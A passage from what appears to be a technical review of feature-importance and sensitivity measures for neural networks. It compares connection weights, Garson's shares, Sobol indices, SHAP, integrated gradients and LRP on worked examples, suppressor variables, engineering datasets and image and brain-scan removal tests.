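"Partly linear" could describe either of two designs. If the hidden units are linear and only the output unit is nonlinear, the output's derivative with respect to each input is that input's connection-weight score times the slope of the output unit. That slope is the same for all inputs, so the scores give the exact ratios between the derivatives in every case. If the hidden units are nonlinear and the output unit is linear, as in most MLPs used for regression, each hidden unit has its own slope and the scores can give the wrong ratios.

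Small weights help because they tend to keep each unit's weighted sum near zero, where tanh, a common S-shaped activation function, is almost linear. Its slope is 1 at zero and stays between 0.91 and 1 for sums between −0.3 and 0.3. A Bayesian neural network trained on a mildly nonlinear system may have mostly units in this range, and its connection weights will then explain its outputs well. We should not expect them to do as well in a network that needs strongly curved units to fit its data.

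### Why connection weights won an earlier comparison

In earlier work in ecology, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared connection weights with Garson's weight shares and other measures on simulated data with known relationships. Connection weights were the most accurate and Garson's weight shares the least.

For nearly linear data, we can see why Garson's method should lose to connection weights. Here are two networks with linear hidden units that both compute y = 3·x1 − 2·x2:

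| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit h_1 | x1 | x1 + x2 |
| Hidden unit h_2 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
| Output | 3·h_1 − 2·h_2 | 0.5·h_1 + 2.5·h_2 |
| Connection-weight scores | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| Garson's shares | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% |

The connection-weight scores are right in both networks. Garson's shares are reasonable in the first, but in the second they do not show the difference between the inputs, because each hidden unit gives both inputs weights of the same size. Training may produce either set of weights, so Garson's ranking depends partly on chance.

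The order can reverse when an effect changes direction. Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let the network be

y = 3·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2),

which equals 3·|x1| + x2.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection-weight score | 0 | 2 |
| Garson's share | 75% | 25% |
| Average size of the change in y when the input rises by 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
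| Sobol index | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Connection weights now rank the more important input last, with a score of exactly zero, while Garson's method gets the order right. Someone who tested the two methods only on systems like this one would recommend Garson's, but neither this result nor better results for connection weights on nearly linear data are a good reason to prefer one method in general. A fair comparison would need formulas with curved effects, effects that change direction, and interactions, and should report the results for each kind separately.

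Input perturbation, in the third row of the table, also gets the order right, because it runs the network instead of reading the weights. Bai also wrote about perturbation with Jia and Cao in *Factor sensitivity analysis with neural network simulation based on perturbation system* (2011), which Cao, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2017) cite in their work on sensitivity analysis for civil engineering. Perturbation does not depend on linear transfer functions, but changing one input at a time can still miss inputs that act together, as in the small network at (1, 1).

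### An input that only cancels noise

So far, a score has counted as wrong if it misdescribes the formula or the network. Some researchers use a different standard, under which a score can be misleading even if it describes the network perfectly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that an input should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target. A suppressor variable has no such relationship, but it improves the prediction by helping the model remove noise from another input.

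They give a case with two inputs. In its simplest form, with all their coefficients set to 1, it is:

x1 = s + d, x2 = d, y = s

Here s is the signal that we want to predict and d is a disturbance unrelated to it. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then:

1. With x1 alone, the best prediction is 0.5·x1, which explains half of the variance of y.
2. With x2 alone, no prediction is better than the mean, because d carries no information about s.
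3. With both inputs, the prediction x1 − x2 is exactly right.

Wilming and colleagues suggest a medical example, in which s is a marker of a disease and the normal level of the marker differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so sex alone doesn't help predict who has it. But a model given a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex from the patient's measurement and make a more accurate diagnosis. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor for the disease or, if she knows that it isn't, that the model cannot be trusted.

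Most of the measures described so far give x2 a substantial score. For the model y = x1 − x2, and for a case with s = 1 and d = 2 where the score is local, they are:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative or connection-weight score | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the input | 4 | 2 |
| Sobol index, sampling the inputs independently | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley effect, keeping the correlation | 0.75 | 0.25 |
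| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or basic LRP, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, keeping the correlation | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| First-order Sobol index, keeping the correlation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Attribution methods are no better than sensitivities here. Because the model is linear, there is no saturation for a baseline to correct, and integrated gradients multiplies the same two slopes by the input values. SHAP gives x2 a small but nonzero score, because adding x2 to x1 changes the expected prediction from 1.5 to 1. The two measures that give x2 a score of zero both score an input by what one can learn about the output from that input alone.

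### The test with 64 pixels

Wilming and colleagues extended this case to images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The signal that distinguishes the classes occupies patches in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class occupies the upper left and upper right corners. Every pixel also has random noise that is correlated between pixels. A model can therefore use the upper right corner to reduce the disturbance in the upper left one, but nothing on the right side of the image is related to the class.

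They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, with 800 images in each dataset for training and 200 for validation. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a single-layer neural network. Both are linear classifiers, and they reached nearly perfect accuracy at the highest signal strength.

They then scored the pixels with more than a dozen methods and measured how well the scores separated the pixels that carry the signal from the rest. They used two metrics. The first, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is the share of signal pixels among all pixels scoring above a threshold, which is set high enough that about 90% of the unrelated pixels fall below it. The second metric is fairer when the model uses only some of the signal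 pixels, because it hardly penalises a method for giving the others low scores. The methods ranked similarly on both.

For scores averaged over all images, the results at the highest signal strength were roughly as follows:

| Result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | Covariance with the output, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution |
| Moderate | SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition |
| Poor | LIME, Anchors, two versions of input permutation |

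PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which are made for neural networks, pass scores back through the layers using covariances estimated from the training data. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, approximates each unit's function near a chosen reference point. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one case, and Anchors searches for a small set of inputs that is enough to keep the prediction the same.

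Methods made for neural networks could also be misled by suppressors. LRP and input permutation gave the lower left corner, which contains only signal, much less importance than the upper right corner, which contains none. The gradient highlighted the upper right corner too, but when Wilming and colleagues evaluated the network methods on single images, it ranked next after PatternNet and PatternAttribution, ahead of LRP. In a second experiment, they removed the signal from the lower left corner so that the model had to rely more on cancelling the disturbance, and the failures became worse.

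One of the best methods, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), is a form of sensitivity analysis in the statisticians' sense. It takes the expected output for each value of an input and measures how much that expectation varies. This measure is the square root of the numerator of the first-order Sobol index, so the two rank inputs identically if the analyst preserves the correlations between inputs. If the analyst samples the inputs independently, as most software for Sobol indices does, the suppressor again gets a substantial score.

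### Whether a suppressor should score zero

The result is weaker evidence against the failing methods than it looks, because the test defines importance as a relationship between a pixel and the class. In these data that relationship is a covariance, and the methods that did best compute covariances. A researcher could find the same pixels without a model by comparing the average images of the two classes. Wilming and colleagues also found that the PatternNet and PatternAttribution scores for a single image closely matched those for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image itself. Scores that are almost the same for every patient would tell a patient little about why the network made its prediction for her.

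A high score for x2 also correctly describes what the model relies on. If the instrument that records x2 breaks and always reads 0, the model y = x1 − x2 outputs s + d instead of s. Its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always predicting the mean. The engineer responsible for that instrument needs to know that the model depends on it, and a score of zero would mislead her.

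Wilming and colleagues accept that influence on the output can be useful to know, for example in debugging. They object that x1 and x2 are correlated and cannot be changed independently, so a method that changes one and holds the other fixed runs the model on cases that do not occur in the data. This is a good objection for sex and a blood marker, but it doesn't apply to the broken instrument, which changes x2 without changing x1.

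Covariance fails in the opposite way. Like Shapley effects, it credits an input that the network ignores if that input is correlated with one the network uses. It can also miss inputs that matter only together, as in y = x1·x2. If x1 and x2 are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, neither is related to y on its own, so neither is important by the test's definition, although together they determine y. Wilming and colleagues recognise this problem for photographs, where the information may lie in how pixels vary together rather than in any single pixel. They say that their linear results are unlikely to hold in nonlinear settings in general, and they leave nonlinear suppressors to future work.

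They suggest that one could combine the two kinds of score by keeping only the inputs that the model uses and that are related to the target. This would remove the suppressor from the clinician's list, as well as any correlated input that the network ignores. But it would also remove the instrument that the engineer has to maintain, so reporting the two scores side by side would be safer.

### Inputs that matter in the world but not in the network

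The opposite of a suppressor is an input that is strongly related to the target but is not necessary for the network's predictions. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (2022) tests this case on a constructed dataset whose variables have known correlational and causal relationships. The explanation techniques rated key variables as unimportant. The paper concludes that such techniques are not reliable even for inferring correlations, and that their results should be read only as statements about the model.

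A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that rainfall x1 raises the groundwater level x2, and that the movement of a slope depends only on the groundwater:

x2 = x1 + e, y = x2

where e stands for everything else that affects the groundwater, and x1 and e are independent with variance 1. A network trained on both inputs can predict y perfectly from x2, so it has no need of x1. If it ignores x1, the derivative and the total Sobol index of rainfall are both zero. Yet rainfall has a correlation of 0.71 with the movement of the slope, and one more unit of rain moves the slope by one more unit.

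The zero derivative for rainfall is correct for this network. If the analyst retrains the network without groundwater as an input, it has to use rainfall, which explains half of the variance. The derivative for rainfall then becomes 1, although the slope being modelled has not changed. An engineer deciding whether to build a drain needs to know that rain acts through the groundwater, but she cannot learn this from the network's scores and has to know it before she interprets them.

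## Tests on engineering data, where retraining changes the ranking

Unlike simulated data, data from a mine or a grain dryer have no known formula behind them, so there is no correct ranking of the inputs to compare with a network's scores. Researchers can still check a ranking in three ways: train several networks on the same data and see whether their rankings agree, apply several measures to one network, or ask whether the ranking fits what engineers know.

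None of these is as good as a known formula. A method that always listed the inputs alphabetically would give every network the same ranking, so consistency doesn't show that a ranking is correct, and experts may find several rankings plausible. Disagreement between networks is more informative than agreement. If two networks predict a mine's behaviour equally well but rank its inputs differently, at least one ranking is wrong about the mine, even though each may accurately describe its own network.

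### Thirty networks trained on the same mines

Cao and colleagues describe a study of ground movement above underground metal mines, which they take from Cao and Qiao (2008), *Neural network committee-based sensitivity analysis strategy for geotechnical engineering problems*. The data are 168 samples from observation stations. Each has six inputs: the depth of excavation, the slope, thickness and length of the ore body, and the consistency of the rock in the upper and lower walls. The three outputs are the movement angles of the upper and lower wall rock and the "avalanche angle". The procedure was:

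1. Train 50 back-propagation networks and 50 radial-basis networks, varying the number of hidden units or layers.
2. Keep the 15 networks of each type with the smallest mean squared error.
3. Rank the six inputs in each of these 30 networks, using derivatives and input perturbation.
4. Add up each input's ranks. An input that always came first would score 30, and one that always came last would score 180.

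The back-propagation networks are MLPs, named here after the algorithm that trains them. In a radial-basis network, a hidden unit responds to how close the inputs are to a stored centre, not to their weighted sum. For networks that predict all three angles together, the published rankings give:

| Input | Radial-basis: ranks (average) | MLP: ranks (average) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of excavation | 1–3 (1.3) | 1–3 (1.5) | 43 |
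| Slope of ore body | 1–6 (3.4) | 1–4 (1.9) | 80 |
| Upper-wall rock consistency | 2–5 (3.3) | 1–5 (3.4) | 101 |
| Lower-wall rock consistency | 1–6 (4.7) | 2–5 (3.3) | 120 |
| Thickness of ore body | 1–6 (3.9) | 4–6 (5.3) | 138 |
| Length of ore body | 3–6 (4.4) | 4–6 (5.5) | 148 |

Depth ranks among the top three inputs in all 30 networks and first in 19, so whichever network an engineer had trained, she would have learned that depth matters. But she could have been badly misled about thickness, which ranks first in one radial-basis network and last in four others, although all five were among the most accurate of their type.

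The MLPs' rankings agree with one another much better than the radial-basis networks' rankings do. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, averages 0.76 between pairs of MLPs and 0.36 between pairs of radial-basis networks. But even among the MLPs, the rank of upper-wall rock consistency varies from first to fifth.

Several things could cause this scatter. *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Geotechnical Engineering System Using Neural Network Ensemble* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) points out that no reliable theory fixes the number of hidden layers or units, that training starts from random weights, and that someone has to decide when to stop it. Correlated inputs make the scatter worse. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023), which retrained one network 50 times from different initial weights,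 explains that when several inputs are informative, the random start can affect which ones a network relies on. Networks that rely on different inputs can be equally accurate.

Some of the scatter in the mining study may come from how the inputs were ranked rather than from training. Cao and colleagues used two measures but published one ranking per network, without explaining how they combined the two. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, because a tiny change can swap two inputs with nearly equal scores. The raw scores would show whether the input that fell from first to fifth lost most of its effect or only a little.

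### Rankings for one angle at a time

Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis for each angle separately. The last column below shows the average rank correlation between pairs of the 30 networks, which can be calculated from the scores.

| Output | Depth | Slope | Upper rock | Lower rock | Thickness | Length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three angles | 43 | 80 | 101 | 120 | 138 | 148 | 0.47 |
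| Upper-wall angle | 49 | 64 | 96 | 114 | 162 | 145 | 0.61 |
| Lower-wall angle | 136 | 87 | 96 | 81 | 75 | 155 | 0.32 |
| Avalanche angle | 98 | 113 | 109 | 121 | 103 | 86 | 0.01 |

Depth ranks first by a clear margin for the three angles together, but fifth for the lower-wall angle. Thickness ranks first for the lower-wall angle and last for the upper-wall angle. A single list of important inputs for "strata movement" therefore hides large differences between the angles, apart from the differences between networks.

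For the avalanche angle, the networks' rankings show no clear agreement. If every network had ranked the inputs at random, each input would score about 105, and the scores would be at least this spread out about one time in five. Cao and colleagues still report a ranking, with length first and depth second, though they say that several of the scores are close. They also mistakenly treat the variance of the six scores as a measure of how predictable an angle is, when it depends only on how closely the networks' rankings agree. Thirty networks could predict an angle very accurately while relying on different inputs, and the variance would be small.

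### Averaging over a committee or an ensemble

Cao and colleagues propose the combined score as a remedy. They call the group of networks a committee if it includes several types of network and an ensemble if it includes only one. They justify the score with the weak law of large numbers, under which the average of many uncorrelated random quantities with the same mean approaches that mean. If each network's rank for an input is the true rank plus a random error, the average over many networks should be close to the true rank. They admit that the law's conditions do not hold exactly, which is partly why they discard inaccurate networks.

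The weaker assumption is that the errors average out to zero. All the networks learn from the same samples, and the analyst scores them with the same measures. If they all rank an input one place too high, the average of a thousand networks will also be one place too high. The mining data suggest such shared errors. The average rank of lower-wall rock is 3.3 among the MLPs and 4.7 among the radial-basis networks, and the scatter within each type would not easily explain a gap that large. If more networks of each type were trained, the two averages would probably settle on different values, and at most one of those can be the true rank.

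A foundation pit provides a better test, because we can partly check the ranking without a network. Pan and colleagues used 25 simulations of a pit's retaining wall. The output is how far the wall moves sideways, and the inputs are the surface load and four soil properties. They selected three network designs, ran each 40 times, and ranked the inputs by perturbation after every run. An input that always came first would score 120.

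The simulations follow an orthogonal design, in which each input takes five values and each value of one input occurs exactly once with each value of every other. Five cases therefore share each value of an input, and averaging the wall's movement over them balances out the separate effects of the other inputs. The last column below gives the difference between the largest and smallest of these averages for each input.

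| Input | Total score over 120 runs | Difference in average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Deformation modulus of soil | 127 | 27.1 cm |
| Poisson's ratio | 235 | 21.7 cm |
| Soil cohesion | 429 | 4.0 cm |
| Internal friction angle | 479 | 5.0 cm |
| Surface load | 530 | 4.9 cm |

The networks correctly identified the two dominant inputs, and Pan and colleagues note that this also fits engineering practice. The order of the other three is much less certain. In one design, cohesion and friction angle scored 150 and 153 over 40 runs, almost a tie. Yet all three designs ranked cohesion third, friction angle fourth and load last, and *Neural Network Ensemble-based Parameter Sensitivity Analysis* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2017) lists cohesion among the most significant factors for such a pit.

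The simulations give little support for that. Cohesion has the smallest difference of the five, and differences of 4 or 5 cm may come from interactions between inputs, which such a small set of simulations cannot separate from the effects of single inputs. The average movement is lower under the heaviest load than under the lightest, the opposite of what one would expect. Part of the discrepancy may be due to the measure, since perturbation changes each input by up to 15% of its average, while the table covers the input's whole range. But agreement between the three network designs is weak evidence for the order of the last three inputs, because all the networks were trained on the same 25 cases.

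In their other civil engineering case, Cao and colleagues simulated 20 notched concrete beams with different material properties. They trained networks to predict the force at three stages of bending, then ranked the properties using the best three networks. The modulus of elasticity came first at a displacement of 0.02 mm, tensile strength at the maximum force, and fracture energy at 0.15 mm. This order makes physical sense because stiffness governs a beam before it cracks, and the energy needed to extend the crack matters more afterwards. But 20 beams are very few, since an MLP with five inputs and only three hidden units already has 22 weights and biases. Networks of this size could fit the data in many ways. Cao and colleagues report one combined ranking for each force, which does not show how much the three networks differed.

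### Whose prediction does an average explain?

An average over networks may be a good answer to a question about the mine or the beam, but it does not explain any one network's output. An engineer using an MLP that relies heavily on upper-wall rock needs to know that it does, even if most other networks rely on it less.

She could instead use the average prediction of all the networks. That average is itself a model, and its derivatives are the averages of the networks' derivatives. Averaging the ranks is different and can give another order. Suppose that x1 and x2 are almost identical in the data and that two accurate networks each use only one of them. All inputs have the same spread, and the effects are:

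| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in network A (rank) | 1 (1) | 0 (3) | 0.6 (2) |
| Effect in network B (rank) | 0 (3) | 1 (1) | 0.6 (2) |
| Average rank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect in the average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The average ranks are tied, although x3 has the largest effect on the average prediction. Anyone explaining an ensemble's prediction should therefore apply the measure to the ensemble as a whole.

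Averaging does not settle disagreements between measures either. Pan, Lehký and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Parameters of Prestressed Concrete Bridge Using Neural Network Ensemble*, analysed a bridge with 21 uncertain inputs and 1,000 simulated cases. For the load at which cracks begin to form, Novák, Lehký and colleagues (2017), in *Methods of Sensitivity Analyses and their Role in Engineering*, compare the ensemble's scores with two measures that need no network. One is the rank correlation between an input and the load. The other varies a single input and records how much the load varies. Each measure is scaled so that its highest score is 1:

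| Input | Rank correlation | Varying one input | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prestressing force | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Tensile strength of joints | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Second prestressing force | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fracture energy of joints | 0.84 | 0.003 | 0.11 |

The measures roughly agree except on fracture energy, and Novák and colleagues do not explain the exception. A likely reason is that the simulated joints with high tensile strength also had high fracture energy. Before scaling, the rank correlation with the load was 0.59 for tensile strength and 0.51 for fracture energy. A correlation of about 0.86 between the two properties could produce the 0.51 even if fracture energy had no effect of its own. In that case, the ensemble's low score for fracture energy was correct, and the correlation was misleading about what would happen if only fracture energy changed.

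In *Neural network ensemble-based sensitivity analysis in structural engineering*, Pan, Novák and colleagues (2020) later compared a larger set of five measures, including connection weights, input perturbation and Sobol indices. They tested them on a simple theoretical case, a beam and a concrete girder. They judged an ensemble of networks better than a single network for sensitivity analysis, and treated correlated inputs separately because correlation affects the measures.

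### Two measures on one rice dryer

Sometimes the rankings disagree within a single network. Zuo, Jibril and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of Online Moisture Prediction Model for Paddy*, trained an MLP to predict the moisture of rice in an industrial dryer. They recorded four runs of 10,000 kg of rice each and averaged the readings over each minute, which gave 4,103 cases. The network had 11 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units. They scored the inputs with both weight products and Sobol indices.

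| | Five highest inputs |
|---|---|
| Weight products | Time, initial moisture, drying temperature, energy used, ambient temperature |
| First-order Sobol index | Time, airspeed, power, initial moisture, exhaust humidity |

The two measures share only two of their top five inputs, time and initial moisture, while two lists of five drawn at random from 11 inputs would share 2.3 on average. Zuo and colleagues see high consistency between the measures because both pick out these two inputs, which are sensible ones to find at the top. Drying temperature, which is in the weight-based top five, comes ninth by first-order Sobol index, and the energy used comes last.

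For energy, the total Sobol index is also low, so interactions do not explain the difference. The weight products may have counted paths that cancel each other, as Garson's method can. This is plausible here because the total energy used rises steadily with time, and the network can learn to use one to correct the other. Zuo and colleagues trained the network with Bayesian regularisation, which favours small weights. That should help a weight-based measure, for the reason given for Bai's Bayesian networks, but the two measures still disagreed.

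Zuo and colleagues do not describe how they sampled the inputs. If they sampled them independently, the Sobol indices may be distorted too, because many cases would combine the first minutes of drying with the energy used in a whole run.

They then trained a new network on each selection of inputs:

| Inputs | Hidden units | Share of variance explained on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 20 | 0.962 |
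| Five chosen by weight products | 14 | 0.966 |
| Five chosen by Sobol analysis | 9 | 0.954 |
| Time, initial moisture and four temperatures | 20 | 0.967 |

The weight-based selection did better than the Sobol selection, but this does not show that the weights described the original network better. A retrained network can make up for a missing input with a correlated one, as in the example of rainfall and groundwater. The Sobol selection also included drying humidity, which ranked only eighth by first-order index, instead of exhaust humidity, which ranked fifth. Neither measure produced the best-performing set of inputs, which came from earlier studies of dryers.

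The differences are small, and the test was easy. Zuo and colleagues chose the test minutes at random from the same four runs as the training minutes, so most of them lie between training minutes with nearly the same readings. Data from a fifth batch of rice would have been a better test of which inputs are worth keeping.

### How often rankings survive new training data

These studies cover a few datasets each. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested stability on a much larger scale, using tables of data from fields such as genomics, house prices and spam detection. For each dataset and method, they:

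1. Split the data at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. Trained a model and computed a global importance ranking. For local methods, they added up the scores over the training cases.
3. Repeated this 100 times with new splits.
4. Compared the ten highest inputs between repeats.

Their main measure of agreement is the average overlap. It takes the share of inputs that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, and so on up to their top ten, and averages the ten shares. With only three places, the lists A, B, C and B, A, C have shares of 0, 1 and 1, so their average overlap is 0.67. A disagreement about the top input therefore lowers the average more than one about the tenth.

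The neural network was an MLP with two hidden layers. The methods for explaining it included the plain gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, replacing inputs with zero, input permutation and Shapley values. On average, the MLP-based scores and Shapley values gave the least consistent rankings, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, gave the most consistent. The MLP-based scores were more stable on datasets with many cases. On a genetic dataset with 71 cases and 4,088 inputs, both the MLP's accuracy and the stability of its rankings were almost zero.

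The attribution methods built for neural networks therefore also have the instability that Cao and colleagues found with derivatives and perturbation. If a retrained network relies on different inputs, a faithful score has to change too. Gan and colleagues did not test Sobol indices or Garson's method, so their results do not show whether a variance-based ranking would be more stable.

The methods also disagreed with each other on the same training data. In classification, the average overlap between two methods was mostly 0.2 to 0.3. LRP and Shapley values on the MLP overlapped more, at 0.6.

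An analyst cannot rely on high accuracy as a sign that a ranking is stable. For example, two linear classifiers made the same prediction in about 92% of cases, but their importance rankings had an average overlap of only 0.34. Within most datasets, the more accurate models did not have noticeably more stable rankings, and the relationship was statistically significant in only two classification and two regression datasets. Across datasets, no method showed a significant relationship, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because each method had at most 13 datasets for a given task and the results varied widely.

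The study may make MLPs look worse than they should, because Gan and colleagues trained the MLP for only two passes through the data in classification and ten in regression. Longer training might have produced steadier rankings. The average overlap also depends on the number of inputs, which may make some datasets look better than they should. Random rankings have an average overlap of 0.42 for the bicycle rental dataset, which has 13 inputs, and about 0.001 for the genetic dataset, which has 4,088. A score of 0.5 would therefore be only slightly above chance for the bicycle data but far above it for the genetic data. This problem does not affect comparisons between methods on the same dataset.

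MLP rankings can be stable on some data. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) retrained models on elite football data with different random seeds and ranked the inputs by SHAP. The average rank correlation between two runs was 0.91 for the MLP and 0.99 for a random forest. The MLPs in the mining study reached 0.76, but they also differed in their hidden layers, so this figure is not strictly comparable with 0.91. An engineer who has trained an MLP only once can't tell whether its ranking is stable without retraining it.

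## Comparisons on deep networks

Researchers who work with image classifiers cannot use knowledge of physics to check pixel scores, so they test the scores against the network itself. They usually delete the inputs that a method scores highest and measure how fast the prediction falls.

### The removal test

For a single prediction, the test has four steps:

1. Score all the inputs and rank them.
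2. Replace the highest-ranked input with a value that carries no information, such as zero or random noise, and run the network again.
3. Replace the next input as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the fall in the output over all the steps, counting the intact input as a step with no fall.

A large average means that the high-scoring inputs were ones the network relied on. Researchers call this property faithfulness.

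We can try the test on the small network with a third input added: y = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1·x3. At (1, 1, 1), the gradient is 0 for x1 and x2 and 0.1 for x3, so x3 ranks first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so x3 ranks last.

| Inputs set to 0 | y, deleting in the gradient's order (x3, x1, x2) | y, deleting in the order of integrated gradients (x1, x2, x3) |
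|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Two | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |
| Average fall | 0.325 | 0.525 |

Integrated gradients perform better, because the gradient fails to identify the two inputs that can substitute for each other. But after a single deletion the gradient performs better, since x3 is the only input that matters on its own. The ranking of the two methods can therefore depend on how many inputs the researcher deletes.

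### Gradients and LRP on photographs

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used the removal test to compare gradient sensitivity with LRP. They took two published convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. One recognised objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other recognised scenes. They tested the object network on 5,040 ImageNet images and the scene network on 5,040 images each from the MIT Places and SUN397 datasets.

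In each image they replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the squares that a method ranked highest. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They measured a pixel's sensitivity by the size of the partial derivatives for its three colour values. They also tested a random order of squares and deconvolution, which passes the output back through the network much as a gradient does but discards negative signals.

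LRP produced the largest average fall on all three datasets, with deconvolution second and sensitivity last. Sensitivity did worse than the random order on SUN397 but better on MIT Places with the same network, at least for the first squares. Samek and colleagues plot the gaps without giving figures, but they note that the lead over the random order was much larger on ImageNet, where the background matters less than in cluttered scenes. Saved as compressed image files, the heat maps averaged 177 to 183 kB for sensitivity and 154 to 155 kB for LRP. Samek and colleagues take a small file as a sign of an uncluttered explanation, but this is weak evidence because a blank heat map would compress best.

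Their main explanation is that the gradient shows what would change the prediction, not what produced it. They add that the gradient describes one particular change to the whole image, while their test replaces a few regions arbitrarily. This is a fair account of the result, and it means that another test could favour the gradient. Among tiny changes of the same overall size to all the pixels together, the one directly against the gradient lowers the output fastest.

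They suggest that the SUN397 result arose because the scene network had been trained on other photographs, so its derivatives on the SUN397 images described a function that training had not shaped properly.

The gap also has a simpler cause, largely unrelated to the two questions. Sensitivity scores have no sign. For y = 2·x1 − 3·x2 at (1, 1), ranking by the size of the derivative puts x2 first, and setting x2 to 0 raises the output by 3. A method that keeps the signs would delete x1 first and lower the output by 2. LRP keeps the signs, which Samek and colleagues count among its advantages. Of their two LRP rules, the basic one did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. In a ReLU network, the basic rule is close to the gradient times the input. The match is only rough here because their version omits the biases and in one setting adds a large number to the denominator. Still, the method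 that did better than sensitivity analysis may itself be closely related to the gradient.

The result from Samek and colleagues is good evidence against ranking the regions of a photograph by the size of the plain gradient. They did not test any variance-based measure, so it tells us nothing about Sobol indices.

### Deleting random groups of inputs

Ancona and colleagues also ran a removal test on a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They deleted pixels one after another by setting them to 0, and compared integrated gradients with scores from setting each pixel alone to 0. For an image of the digit zero, the single-pixel scores were better at first at finding the pixels with the greatest effect, but integrated gradients were ahead after about 20 deletions. The three-input example shows the same pattern. Ancona and colleagues likewise conclude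 that single-pixel scores describe each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients better capture the effect of many pixels together.

To test this systematically, they measured how closely each method met their Sensitivity-n requirement, that the scores of any n inputs add up to the change in output from deleting them:

1. Pick n inputs at random, set them to 0 and record the change in the output.
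2. Add up the scores of those n inputs.
3. Repeat this for 100 random groups and compute the correlation between the sums and the changes.
4. Average the correlation over about 1,000 cases, and repeat for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the inputs.

Deleting random groups avoids relying on a single deletion order. However, the correlation can be perfect even when the sums are wrong, for example if every score is ten times too large.

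Ancona and colleagues trained an MLP and a convolutional network on MNIST, with four activation functions. One-at-a-time removal did best for the smallest groups of inputs, as it must for n = 1, where its score is the change being measured. Its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. For effects that involve many inputs, they recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. DeepLIFT gave nearly the same results as integrated gradients. In the MLP with tanh units, the gradient times the input gave results closer to one-at-a-time removal than the other methods did, which suggests that the slope at the image was close to the average slope between the image and zero.

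Basic LRP failed in networks with sigmoid units. It replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of the unit's output to its weighted sum. For a weighted sum of 0.01, a sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Such large ratios can give a few inputs almost all of the score. This matters for engineering, where many older MLPs have sigmoid units.

The most directly relevant result for MLPs comes from a very shallow one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods were equivalent, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every group size. Ancona and colleagues conclude that the network behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing independently. An analyst with such a network gains nothing from a method that works through the layers, because multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same scores.

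Ancona and colleagues left the plain gradient out of the comparison because it is usually taken as an absolute value, which cannot show evidence against a class. Even in a linear model, it can rank the inputs differently from the attributions, as it did for the saver with two investments. The two agree on the words present in a review if each input is 1 for a present word and 0 for an absent one, except for the sign, which the absolute value removes.

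The methods agreed less on more complex networks. In a network that processed the reviews word by word and multiplied the values of some units together, DeepLIFT's results no longer matched those of integrated gradients. On Inception v3, a large image classifier, every gradient-based method was poor at predicting whether deleting pixels would raise or lower the output.

### Brain scans

When researchers use a network as a tool for studying something else, they may not want an explanation that is faithful to the network. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, compared nine explanation methods on networks that infer what a person is doing or feeling from a scan of brain activity. They used three datasets, with 44, 44 and 58 people. In one, the network had to tell whether a person was moving the tongue, a hand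 or a foot. They trained each convolutional network ten times, and average accuracy on new people was between 78% and 96%.

To assess agreement with existing knowledge, they compared the scores with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans, which tests each voxel (a small cube of the brain) separately, and with a meta-analysis drawing on 13,459 publications. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, all of which they class as sensitivity analysis, agreed best with these references. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass, and Guided GradCAM combines guided backpropagation's output with a coarser map from the last convolutional layer.

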